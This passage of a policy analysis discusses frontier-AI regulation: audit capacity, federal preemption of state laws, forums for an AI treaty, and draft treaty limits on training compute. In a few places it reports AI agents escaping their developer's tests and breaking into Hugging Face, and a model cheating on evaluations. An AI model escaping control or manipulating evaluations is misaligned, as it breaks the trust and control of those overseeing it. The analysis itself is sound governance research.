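These thresholds exempt some dangerous models. A start-up that raised $2 billion from investors and trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, but had no sales yet, would not have to be audited under SB 315 or the FRONTIER Act. The secretary could still issue an emergency order against it. For models with abilities such as helping with biological weapons, lawmakers would do better to drop the revenue test and fund small developers' audits with public money or a levy on larger firms.

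### Too few reviewers

The number of reviews will grow. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, or an average of roughly 57 new models a year. At the sample audit plan's 310 staff-days per model, reviewing them would take about 17,700 staff-days a year, or 80 full-time specialists working 220 days each. At $3,000 a day, this would cost $53 million a year. Reviewing substantially modified versions would add to the staff time and cost.

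Congress could afford this. Khan reads a June House draft as implying about $100 million a year for CAISI, but thinks it will be harder to hire experts, because AI companies would pay them far more. She adds that because there are only about five leading developers, the government could do the assessments itself sooner than it could build and certify a private assessment industry. The NSA already has people who understand hacking, but as a spy agency it may want to keep the abilities it finds for itself. Having two agencies do the review would reduce this conflict of interest but require more staff.

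Because the agency has limited staff, a law could start with the few models that set a new record on hacking or biology tests, then lower the threshold as the agency hires. If the law covered every frontier model from the first day, the agency would routinely miss deadlines, and under the American AI Security Act each missed deadline would allow a model to be released without review.

### Federal override of state law

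As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency, audits and incident reports for frontier AI. The summary from Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of what the clause targets, although the word "new" might seem to spare existing laws. Sources also disagreed about the reach of the Great American AI Act, an earlier draft by the same two sponsors. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that it could override all three laws, but Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that it would not override laws such as SB 315.

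Developers want one set of rules instead of fifty. For now, the differences between state laws are small. California allows 15 days to report a serious incident, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. New York defines a catastrophe as harm to 100 people, and the other two define it as harm to more than 50. A company can usually meet all three laws by following the strictest. The case for a single set of rules would be stronger if many more states passed laws, which is plausible now that Democrats have taken full control of six more states.

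Opponents fear a weak federal standard that no state could improve on. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, said the earlier draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". The FRONTIER Act does allow larger penalties than Illinois law, since a violation lasting 30 days could cost $30 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. But only the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model. If the secretary chose not to, a state could not do so under its own frontier law.

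The FRONTIER Act would give officials 180 days to write the rules on safety frameworks and verifiers. If the override began on the day of enactment, the state duties could disappear about six months before the federal ones were in operation, or longer if officials were late. Khan raises the same concern about OpenAI's proposal. Congress could avoid this gap by letting each state duty lapse only when its federal counterpart is in operation.

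Trahan's outline of 19 November would instead keep state laws that protect people more than the federal law does and override only the weaker ones. She had not published bill text by 26 November. Lieu is drafting his own testing and audit bill on the same principle. This approach would preserve the Illinois audit but give developers less of the uniformity they want.

SB 315 contains a way to reduce the duplication. Illinois officials can designate a federal law whose incident reporting and independent audit requirements are at least substantially equivalent to the state's, and a developer that follows that law counts as complying with SB 315 to that extent. If the developer breaks the federal rules, it also violates the Illinois act. If other states copied this clause, a developer could use one federal audit in all of them without Congress overriding any state law.

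## Choosing the parties and the forum for a treaty

The American bills could restrain developers in the United States, but none of them could stop a company in Beijing from publishing a model's weights. Governments need a treaty to do that. They have to decide who should join it and where to negotiate it before drafting the text, because a forum's voting rules can make strict limits impossible.

### From proposal to binding law

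A treaty usually begins with a mandate, a decision by a group of states to negotiate on a subject. Delegates can cite the mandate for years to exclude a topic from the talks. Officials should therefore check whether the states have agreed to negotiate or only to discuss, whether the result must be legally binding, whether they will decide by vote or by consensus, and when they must finish.

During negotiations, delegates put disputed words in square brackets and remove the brackets as they reach agreement. States that accept the final text can sign it. Signing normally doesn't bind a state to the treaty's terms, but the state must not defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to join. The treaty binds the state once it has entered into force and the state has ratified it.

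Each country's constitution determines who has to approve ratification. In the United States, the president must submit the treaty to the Senate, where two-thirds of the senators present have to consent. In the new Senate, the Democrats would need 11 Republicans to reach that threshold, the same number they would need to override a veto. A president can also make an executive agreement without the Senate, but a successor can abandon it more easily than a treaty.

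A treaty enters into force when enough states have ratified it. A low threshold brings it into force quickly, but it may then bind only a few countries. Requiring every state on a list to ratify gives each of them a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 listed states. Several of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified, so the treaty is still not in force 30 years later. Drafters of an AI treaty could have the duty to report incidents start after a handful of ratifications, and the limits on development start only when both the United States and China have joined. Neither country would then have to restrain its developers alone, and other states could begin reporting incidents before both had joined.

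### Treaty, declaration or framework convention

A political declaration, such as the Paris Call, skips most of these stages. A government can sign one in a day without asking its parliament and loses only some of its reputation by breaking it.

A framework convention is a binding treaty that sets out general duties and establishes regular meetings of its members. The members add specific limits later in protocols, which each state ratifies separately. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer did not limit any chemicals, but the Montreal Protocol added limits two years later. The Kyoto Protocol to the 1992 climate convention did not enter into force until 2005, and the United States never ratified it.

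States could agree now to report AI incidents and leave capability thresholds, which need frequent revision, to a later protocol. Governments might then take credit for the framework treaty and never accept a limit. If several yearly meetings pass without a draft protocol that contains a number or a named test, that has probably happened. A deadline for the first protocol, and a rule that lets a majority adopt it, would make this less likely.

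### Four routes

| Route | What exists in late 2026 | Main advantage | Likely failure | Early sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN process open to all | A scientific panel and a yearly dialogue | Every country has a seat | A text too weak to change anything | Sessions end without a mandate or deadline |
| Regional convention open to others | The Council of Europe's AI convention | The text is finished | Wide exemptions and slow ratification | Many signatures, few ratifications |
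| Club of like-minded states | The September call and the Paris Call | Members can agree on strict rules | The main developers' home countries stay out | Members grant exemptions to keep their access to models |
| The United States and China first | An incident channel, a dialogue and a spoken understanding on military AI | It covers most frontier developers | Rivalry ends the talks | Postponed meetings and no written text |

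### The United Nations

In 2025 the UN General Assembly created two AI bodies through resolution 79/325, neither of which can negotiate a treaty or bind anyone. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who summarise the evidence each year but may not prescribe policy. Yoshua Bengio and the Nobel laureate Maria Ressa chair it, according to IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments and others together once a year.

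The panel could still help with a treaty. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, argues that international agreements cannot proceed unless states share a basic assessment of the risks. The case for the dialogue is weaker so far. Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026) wrote *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture* before the dialogue's first session in July. They asked for a short list of workstreams with named leaders and a regular reporting cycle, and warned that without these, countries would attend the dialogue and ignore it.

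UN talks on cyberattacks show how long such negotiations can last. According to The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, they began with a first expert group in 2004 and produced 11 voluntary norms in 2015. The group then deadlocked over self-defence and the laws of war, and the General Assembly set up two rival tracks, one sponsored by Russia and one backed by the United States. A permanent UN body has since taken over, and its norms are still voluntary.

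However, the General Assembly can act without consensus. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus, and within days the Assembly adopted the same text by a large majority. A majority could likewise open AI negotiations over American objections, but it could not make the United States join.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the first international treaty on AI meant to be legally binding. The Council is a human rights organisation separate from the EU. Its 46 member states negotiated the treaty with the EU and 11 other countries, including the United States and Japan, and opened it for signature in September 2024. The EU, the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Japan have all signed.

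The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. None had done so by the middle of 2025. The convention binds nobody until it enters into force, so an official should check the current number of ratifications in the Council's online treaty register before relying on the convention.

Parties to the convention must assess AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. But the convention sets no capability threshold, and its exemptions cover much of what a frontier AI treaty would address. National defence is outside its scope. A party does not have to apply it to activities that protect national security, or to research on systems that are not yet in use, unless the testing could interfere with people's rights. A developer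 could therefore argue that most of its work on an unreleased model is exempt. Each party also chooses whether to apply the convention's duties directly to private companies or to address the risks from those companies through other measures.

The parties could later add a protocol on frontier models. China would be difficult to include because it is outside the Council and did not take part in the negotiation. Such countries can join only after the convention is in force, and only if all existing parties agree.

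### A club of willing states

The leaders behind the September call and the Paris Call could start negotiating among themselves now, but without the United States and China. India did not sign the September call either.

Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr think member countries can use access to their markets as leverage. According to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), they want countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members to admit a model only if it has passed mandatory tests and an independent audit. They also suggest preparing a common position, including red lines, for the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

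Such a condition could work on closed models but would hardly work on open-weight ones. Wilkinson and colleagues also give reason to doubt that the members would hold firm, since middle powers fear losing access to the best models and few countries have copied the EU's AI rules. If an American company withheld its newest model, businesses in the member states would press their governments for an exemption. A larger club could resist better because leaving its market would cost the company more, so it matters a great deal whether India and Japan join.

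### Washington and Beijing

When Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* found the two governments' accounts similar, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries will also speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces.

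The researcher Christopher LaRoche says in The Straits Times that if AI agents like the ones that escaped from OpenAI's tests got into Chinese infrastructure, Washington would have no clear way without the channel to assure Beijing that this was not a deliberate attack. But the investor Stephen Wu asks in the same article whether the agreement defines an incident, and who would answer at each end.

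The US-China dialogue on AI began inside trade negotiations. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first exchange in September. Negotiators left the details for November, according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster. The post predicted that they would discuss what counts as a major risk, which incidents each side must report and how quickly, and how to involve more countries.

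Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This goes further than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* did not find it in any written statement from the talks, and on 28 November Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how it would work. As a red line, it identifies the prohibited act and the two countries involved, but includes no test for whether the line has been crossed and no consequence for crossing it. A general can also always decide that an operation is not "major".

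*Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump also said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if the regulations would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". Three days before the meeting, his Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips.

According to United Daily News, the two countries agreed to hold the next round of the dialogue on 27 November. On 24 November, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposed in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that they next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent had said he expected to exchange best practices for testing models before release. A shared test would be more valuable than another statement of principle, because either country could use it at home even if the talks broke down.

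### The autonomous-weapons talks in Geneva

The UN-backed talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human control, are the closest thing to a test of the consensus route. States have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a framework convention with 128 parties and five protocols on particular kinds of weapon. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

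Before the convention's review conference in November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority initially backed a proposal for a binding protocol by 2028. A dozen states and the International Committee of the Red Cross supported a one-year deadline.

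Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda. The United States then proposed spending five years on optional guidelines, according to KPBS's *Killer robots*. By Thursday evening the main parts of the majority's proposal were in square brackets. Løvold recorded how the wording changed after that.

| Time | Wording under discussion | What it would have meant |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 | New law, with a deadline |
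| Thursday evening | "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" | Possibly no negotiation |
| Friday afternoon | A "framework protocol" that would mainly "specify" and "codify" existing law | New rules only "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" | No promise of a protocol |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Bans still possible, legal force undecided |
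| Saturday, by 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | No mention of negotiation or bans |

States accepted the last version early on 21 November. They have two years to work on the instrument, which could be a binding protocol or a set of optional guidelines. The mandate requires consensus, so Russia, the United States or any other party can block a binding result in 2028 too.

Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the two news reports support his outline. His account also suggests that the United States and Russia played different parts. The United States preferred guidelines and helped to weaken the text during the week, while Russia reportedly refused the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" on the last night. Diplomats said the Russian delegation had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind.

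The consensus rule gave the two powers bargaining leverage as well as a veto. A state content with no agreement can wait, while states that want one have to keep offering concessions as time runs out. The majority made five or six concessions in one night. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", and it did allow the talks to continue. But the states that wanted a treaty got a mandate that specifies little more than a deadline.

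They can still negotiate elsewhere. Supporters of bans on landmines and cluster munitions left the same forum and concluded their own treaties in 1997 and 2008, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither.

### What Geneva predicts for frontier AI

The weapons protocol had twelve years of talks, majority support and the Pope's backing, but these did not change the minds of governments that wanted to avoid a binding commitment. A treaty on frontier AI would probably fare no better in a forum that requires consensus. The United States opposes international control of AI even more openly than it opposed the protocol, and more money is at stake. Wilkinson and colleagues add that China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes.

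The cases differ in other respects. Russia did the most damage in Geneva, but it is not a leader in AI. A treaty between only the United States and China would cover most frontier developers. Armed forces want autonomous weapons to harm an enemy, whereas a model that escapes its developer's control may harm the developer's own country first. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute points out that people can easily buy or build some autonomous weapons, but few organisations have the chips to train a frontier model.

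Walking out of the forum would also achieve less for AI than it did for landmines. A landmine treaty without the United States still gets mines cleared in the countries that join, but an AI treaty without the United States and China would apply to very few frontier models unless its members used their markets as leverage. So the Geneva talks are good evidence about the consensus rule and much weaker evidence about a bilateral agreement. The prospects for a bilateral agreement are still poor. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, calls an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

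### Whether agreement needs a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues think rapid progress may become possible only after a crisis. As long as the United States and China put national advantage first, better summits will not produce agreement. A disaster focuses attention, makes inaction more damaging and weakens the people who normally block decisions. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, states that had argued for years adopted two conventions by September, one on early warning and one on assistance. The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to new international rules for banks.

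They do not hope for a crisis, and they see the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a warning. In the cases they studied, governments did best when they could use existing institutions, experts and monitoring. They therefore recommend drafting treaties with agreed red lines before a crisis, giving national AI institutes a formal role in emergencies, and building private channels between rivals.

The paper appeared in March 2026, four months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Since the break-in, and partly because of it, governments have issued the September call and the Paris Call, and the United States and China have agreed on an incident channel. None of these texts sets a binding limit. That fits the Chatham House view, because the break-in killed nobody and may have been too small to overcome the resistance. The governments' response also suggests that they will take small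 steps after a small shock.

States have occasionally agreed to limits before a crisis. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit before anyone had stationed one there. Waiting for a shock to make a treaty possible is a poor plan for an engineered pandemic, because the shock would be the harm the treaty was meant to prevent. A crisis could even make agreement harder if each side suspected the other of causing it.

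Koh and Walton (2026) argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* that the warnings from AI companies' own leaders require urgent international legal efforts now. Lawyers have several routes, including an Assembly mandate, a protocol to the European convention, a treaty among willing states, and an executive agreement between the United States and China, which is the only one of the four that depends on Trump's consent from the start.

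The Atlantic Council published *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI. Don't count them out either* (2026) ten days before the September summit. Both parts of the title have proved true so far. The two leaders have not slowed AI down, but they have opened a new channel. In *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?*, the Seoul law professor Lee writes that emergency measures like this are perhaps the most countries can agree on for now, since a global agreement could take years.

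Scholars also disagree about whether to build a new institution. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) consider strengthening existing institutions the most desirable and realistic path, because rivalry between states hinders anything more ambitious. A post on the international law site Völkerrechtsblog argues for a dedicated body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, starting from a proposal China made in July 2025. If Chatham House is right about crises, supporters of a new body should set it up soon, even with modest powers, because there will be no time to build one during an emergency.

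### What developing countries want

Developing countries hold most of the votes in the General Assembly, and many of them rank the risks differently. In her interview with Goldberg, Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation recalls that many developing countries wanted the negotiations on the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN text, to cover access to AI and its use for development. Some suspected that richer states would use safety as a reason to keep AI from them, as they felt had happened with nuclear technology. Dwan now sees more agreement that safety needs discussion.

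Countries that mostly import AI also have their own reasons to want rules. Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* (2026) argues that African countries may suffer more than their share of fraud, cyberattacks and lost jobs from systems that others built. Bąk and colleagues write that Asian policymakers are so busy keeping pace with foreign technology that they have barely discussed catastrophic risk. Bąk and colleagues ask for trained regulators, judges and auditors, and for tests in local languages.

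A treaty could offer these things in return for support, along with early warnings from other countries' audits. Providing them would mean giving up far less than sharing advanced models, which Western governments resisted in the Russian resolution in November. Open-weight models are a harder problem. The Indian Express points out that Chinese ones already power applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America, so a ban on publishing weights would take away the cheapest access these countries have. They are more likely to support a treaty that restricts only models that cross a defined danger line and leaves the rest free to download.

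### Combining the routes

A government can pursue more than one route. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 began with the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom, and more than 100 states later joined. A middle power that wants limits on frontier AI could work in the opposite order, starting with a club of other states and bringing in the major powers later. The club can draft the text and the tests now, without anyone's permission, and offer the United States and China the part on incident reports first, since both have already accepted the idea. The text should let any state join later without the unanimous consent of existing members. If the United States still refuses, the club can ask the UN General Assembly to adopt the text by majority vote.

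The main danger is a second, competing text. China could gather supporters around its proposed organisation while Europeans gather theirs around the September call, much as the cyber talks split into two tracks. Governments could then join whichever text was less demanding. To avoid that, the drafters should bring China in before the text is final, even if this means giving up some of the strictest clauses.

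## Drafting treaty limits on AI development

A treaty on AI development can cap the size of training runs, require developers to stop at agreed warning signs, or regulate how they work. The most complete draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), caps training runs. It has fifteen articles, with a commentary on each. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. A conference version followed in July (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026). An earlier draft, the 2023 Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, also proposed a worldwide cap on training compute.

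Article I of the MIRI draft forbids each party from developing or deploying superintelligence, or letting anyone in its jurisdiction do so. Since nobody knows when further progress would produce superintelligence, the article also forbids activities that "materially advance" toward it.

The draft defines superintelligence as an AI so superhuman that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could test for that, so Article II presumes that anyone who exceeds the treaty's training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. In practice, the prohibition depends mostly on these numerical limits.

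### The three thresholds

| Threshold | Training compute | Rule above it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored Threshold | 10^22 FLOP | The developer needs approval, and the treaty's agency monitors the run |
| Strict Post-training Threshold | 10^23 FLOP | No further training of an existing model |
| Strict Threshold | 10^24 FLOP | No training at all |

Anyone may train a model using less than 10^22 FLOP without telling the agency. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must show the agency its code and data and may use only techniques on an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present, must agree in writing before the run starts. The agency can authorise exceptions for purposes such as medical technology, self-driving cars and safety tests, and these may exceed 10^24 FLOP.

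The upper limit is a hundredth of the 10^26 FLOP at which the Illinois law begins to apply. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded it. People could keep using those models, but nobody could use more than 10^23 FLOP to improve one. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but they chose to limit compute because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They call the limits their best guesses.

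A developer can save effort by training with less precise numbers, and might then claim that each operation counts for less toward the limit. The draft prevents this by counting the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. It is less clear about repeated training. Ten post-training runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP on the same model would each stay below the limit but total 9 × 10^23 FLOP. Inspectors could refuse to approve them, but a better rule would count all runs on one model together.

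### Why a fixed limit wears out

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, as developers find better training methods. If efficiency grows by a factor *g* each year, a fixed limit permits *g*^*t* times as much effective training after *t* years, so the treaty would have to divide the limit by *g*^*t* to hold ability constant. The table also shows a hypothetical worse case in which efficiency grows by a factor of six each year.

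| Years after the treaty starts | Effective training at a fixed limit, if efficiency triples each year | Limit needed to hold ability constant | Effective training at a fixed limit, if efficiency grows sixfold each year | Limit needed to hold ability constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10^24 | 1 | 10^24 |
| 1 | 3 times | 3.3 × 10^23 | 6 times | 1.7 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 9 times | 1.1 × 10^23 | 36 times | 2.8 × 10^22 |
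| 3 | 27 times | 3.7 × 10^22 | 216 times | 4.6 × 10^21 |

At the faster rate, a run equivalent to the original limit would fall below the Monitored Threshold within three years, so nobody would have to report it. The draft also lets people keep sets of chips outside monitored facilities, up to the capacity of 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. A set of that size would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. After three years of progress, it could complete an equivalent run in 27 days at the slower rate and in less than four days at the faster one.

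This has probably already happened to some extent. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train its V3 model, released in December 2024. If efficiency triples each year, a developer could have matched that model within the treaty's limit by December 2025, a month after the draft appeared.

Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2 on its own. That is about two years of progress at the slower rate, and an agency that reviewed its limits once a year might notice such a jump too late.

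A training limit also does not cover improvements that developers make after training. Two researchers at Anglia Ruskin University argue that much progress now comes from better inference (running trained models), memory, tools and coordination between agents, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists release new 'four as' framework to tackle key ethical challenges*. The MIRI draft lets existing models keep running because, in August 2025, none obviously seemed able to contribute much to building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues warn that once a model can cause a catastrophe through its use alone, a treaty has to control use as well, which requires more intrusive monitoring. Negotiators would have to consider whether models have reached that point, given GPT-6 Astra's success on AISI's hardest hacking simulation.

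### Restricting research

The draft's main response to this erosion is to slow the progress that causes it. Article VIII restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for spreading training across unmonitored sites, and better AI chips or ways to make them. The agency would classify each restricted activity as either banned or controlled, and controlled activities could continue under supervision. The article also forbids funding, teaching or publishing banned research. Research on specific applications such as drug discovery, climate models or medical diagnosis remains unrestricted if it doesn't advance general abilities.

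Even an imperfect ban could help a lot. If it slowed efficiency growth from 3 times a year to 1.5 times a year, a fixed limit would permit 3.4 times as much effective training after three years as at the start, instead of 27 times.

This is also the part of the draft that the United States would find hardest to carry out. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that government classification of AI research would be a "classic prior restraint", a ban on speech before it is published. American courts seldom allow this, and a treaty cannot override the Constitution. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not model weights, so limits on training and on releasing weights may be easier to defend than limits on ideas. The closest precedent is a 1946 law that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone produces it. The Supreme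 Court has never ruled on whether that law is constitutional.

If the United States could implement the training limit but not the research ban, the limit would have to fall faster. The way the treaty revises its numerical limits would then matter more than their initial values.

### Who may change the limits

The draft creates two bodies. The Executive Council initially consists of the United States and China, and each can veto any decision. The Coalition Technical Body does the daily work, including proposing new thresholds. Its director-general can change a threshold immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Larger amendments also need the agreement of every council member. The council must consider suggestions from other countries but can reject them.

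Scher and colleagues see the consensus requirement as a protection because neither country can relax the limits on its own. But each improvement in training methods weakens the limits, so either country can in effect relax them by refusing to lower them. The Geneva talks showed how much power a consensus rule gives to a state that is content with no decision.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same thresholds but a different agency. The agency's 15-member council consists of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries. If members cannot agree on a new threshold within 24 hours, a majority of those voting decides. This makes the limit easier to update, but a majority could also overrule the United States or China, and neither is likely to join on those terms.

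A third option would keep the veto but divide the treaty's limit by three every year unless both countries agreed to skip a reduction. A deadlock on the council would then leave the rules roughly as strict as before. However, the limit could become needlessly tight if progress slowed and one country refused to adjust it. Under the Montreal Protocol, a milder model, a qualified majority of members can tighten existing limits for everyone.

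### Stages and withdrawal

Scher and colleagues don't expect states to accept all this at once, and they sketch six possible stages:

1. The United States and China jointly renounce certain uses, including first use of AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.
2. They open secure channels, exchange confidential reports on their most consequential systems once a year, and tell each other before large training runs.
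3. They negotiate limits and test ways of checking them.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Governments and researchers work on making superintelligence safe.
6. Developers build it under common safeguards.

By late 2026 the two countries had the incident channel and the spoken understanding on military AI, which are parts of the first two stages. They had not agreed to report their systems or to announce training runs in advance. Advance notice would be a sensible next step, because it forbids nothing and would show negotiators how many runs a limit would affect.

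The full agreement has no end date. The commentary suggests lifting the restrictions once researchers have a multi-year record of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and agree that their methods work on superintelligence. Meeting these conditions could take decades.

A state may leave the treaty if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, but it must give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year, it must give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After leaving, it would still face countermeasures if it tried to build superintelligence.

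These terms could restrain a small country that depends on imported chips. They would do less to restrain the United States or China, since a country that leaves because it distrusts its rival is unlikely to disarm first. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions didn't stop North Korea's nuclear programme after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They mention stronger barriers, such as switches that let each of the two countries permanently shut off the other's chips, but leave them out of the draft.

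### Less restrictive designs

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, thinks it more realistic to negotiate when to brake than to negotiate a permanent speed limit. Wagman, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, expects the two countries to go on disagreeing about surveillance, censorship and military AI. But neither would gain from losing control of a system or from enabling a biological catastrophe. They could therefore agree in advance on warning signs and on which development steps must slow or stop when the signs appear. Her examples include:

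- rapid growth in the AI research that AI systems do on their own
- more sophisticated attempts to manipulate evaluations
- sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities
- unusual increases in computing
- methods that make it harder for people to see what AI systems are doing

This design is less vulnerable to erosion because several of the signs measure what models do, regardless of how much compute went into them. But someone still has to set a numerical threshold for each sign. A month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated unusually often, which might have counted as the second sign. Whether that finding would have stopped anything would have depended on how much cheating the treaty allowed.

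The treaty must also specify which developers have to pause when a warning sign appears. If only the developer where it appears must pause, rivals can catch up, which gives that developer a strong reason to hide the sign. If everyone must pause, a country that is behind loses less than the leader and may welcome false alarms. A reasonable compromise would require all developers above an agreed level of ability to pause the same step for a fixed period while outside examiners check the evidence.

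Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that the process of development and deployment can be constrained in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. A treaty based on this principle might, for example, require each member to make its developers isolate dangerous tests, record what their agents do and admit independent auditors. These duties would resemble the audits that some countries are already introducing, so governments could adopt them sooner than a cap.

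The treaty could apply such duties to companies above a certain size, whatever models they train. A paper from the think tank Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends this approach for domestic regulation, partly because compute thresholds quickly go out of date. However, a small company with a very efficient method could escape rules based on company size.

| Design | What it forbids | Whom it binds | What it leaves free |
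|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Training above 10^24 FLOP, and research that leads towards superintelligence | Member states and everyone in their jurisdiction | Existing models, small training runs, most specialised systems |
| Warning signs, after Wagman | Specified development steps once an agreed sign appears | The United States and China, and through them their developers | All development until a sign appears |
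| Auditable duties, after Martin and Kelly | Development or release that breaks the required process | Developers, through each member's national law | Any model whose developer meets the duties |

If a company planned a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the MIRI draft would forbid it, since the run is 500 times the limit. Under the second design, the company could start unless the size of the run was itself a warning sign, but it might have to stop partway. Under the third, it could finish the run if auditors were satisfied with its precautions. The MIRI draft is the only one of the three that would prevent a model that is uncontrollable in a way nobody has a test for, but it is also the only one that would deprive the public of a safe and useful model.

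### The case for and against a ban

Miotti (2026) argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that a ban is in every country's interest because a superintelligence could overpower any government, including the one whose companies built it. Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, adds that even a country that learned to control such a system could not stop a careless rival. He also thinks the chance to act may pass within a few years. Building advanced AI now takes rare chips and huge data centres, but better algorithms and hardware could make such projects too small to find.

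Miotti tells sceptics that people also once thought nuclear non-proliferation was unrealistic, and that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The comparison supports his case less than he suggests, because four countries have acquired nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Scher and colleagues say that even one superintelligence would be too many.

Critics object first to the lost benefits. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would forgo useful AI abilities, end the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk leaking sensitive information to inspectors. Existing services would continue, but general-purpose models would hardly improve, perhaps for decades. Scher and colleagues hope the research limits will do negligible damage outside AI. That seems optimistic for the ban on better ways of making AI chips, since some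 of the same processes produce phone chips.

They reply that many experts put the risk of extinction from AI at around 10%, and that governments don't accept far smaller risks from nuclear plants. In a 2023 survey of researchers that they cite, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. These figures are opinions, and the other 62% of respondents gave a lower chance. The argument also depends on how far a ban would reduce the risk, since a government can find a 10% risk unacceptable and still doubt that this treaty would remove most of it. The authors concede that leaders might one day have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of abandoning the treaty and racing.

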